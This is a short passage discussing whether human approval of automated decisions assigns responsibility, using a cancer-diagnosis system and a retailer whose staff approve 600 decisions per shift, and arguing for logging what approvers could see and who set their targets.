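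Matthias doubts that human checking could be a general solution. He argues that if a competent expert could verify every diagnosis by the cancer system, nobody would need the system. This overstates the problem, because checking an answer can take much less time than producing it. For example, a nurse can confirm in a few seconds that a letter has the right patient's name on it. But an approver can't take responsibility for something they have neither the time nor the information to judge.

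An approval field in the log is therefore not enough to assign blame. The retailer should also record what the employee could see, how long they had the case open, and whether they could refuse without a penalty. Keeping such detailed records is close surveillance of staff, so the retailer would need to restrict who can read them. It should also record who set the target of 600 decisions per shift, since that manager may have had more control over the wrong denial than the employee who approved it.
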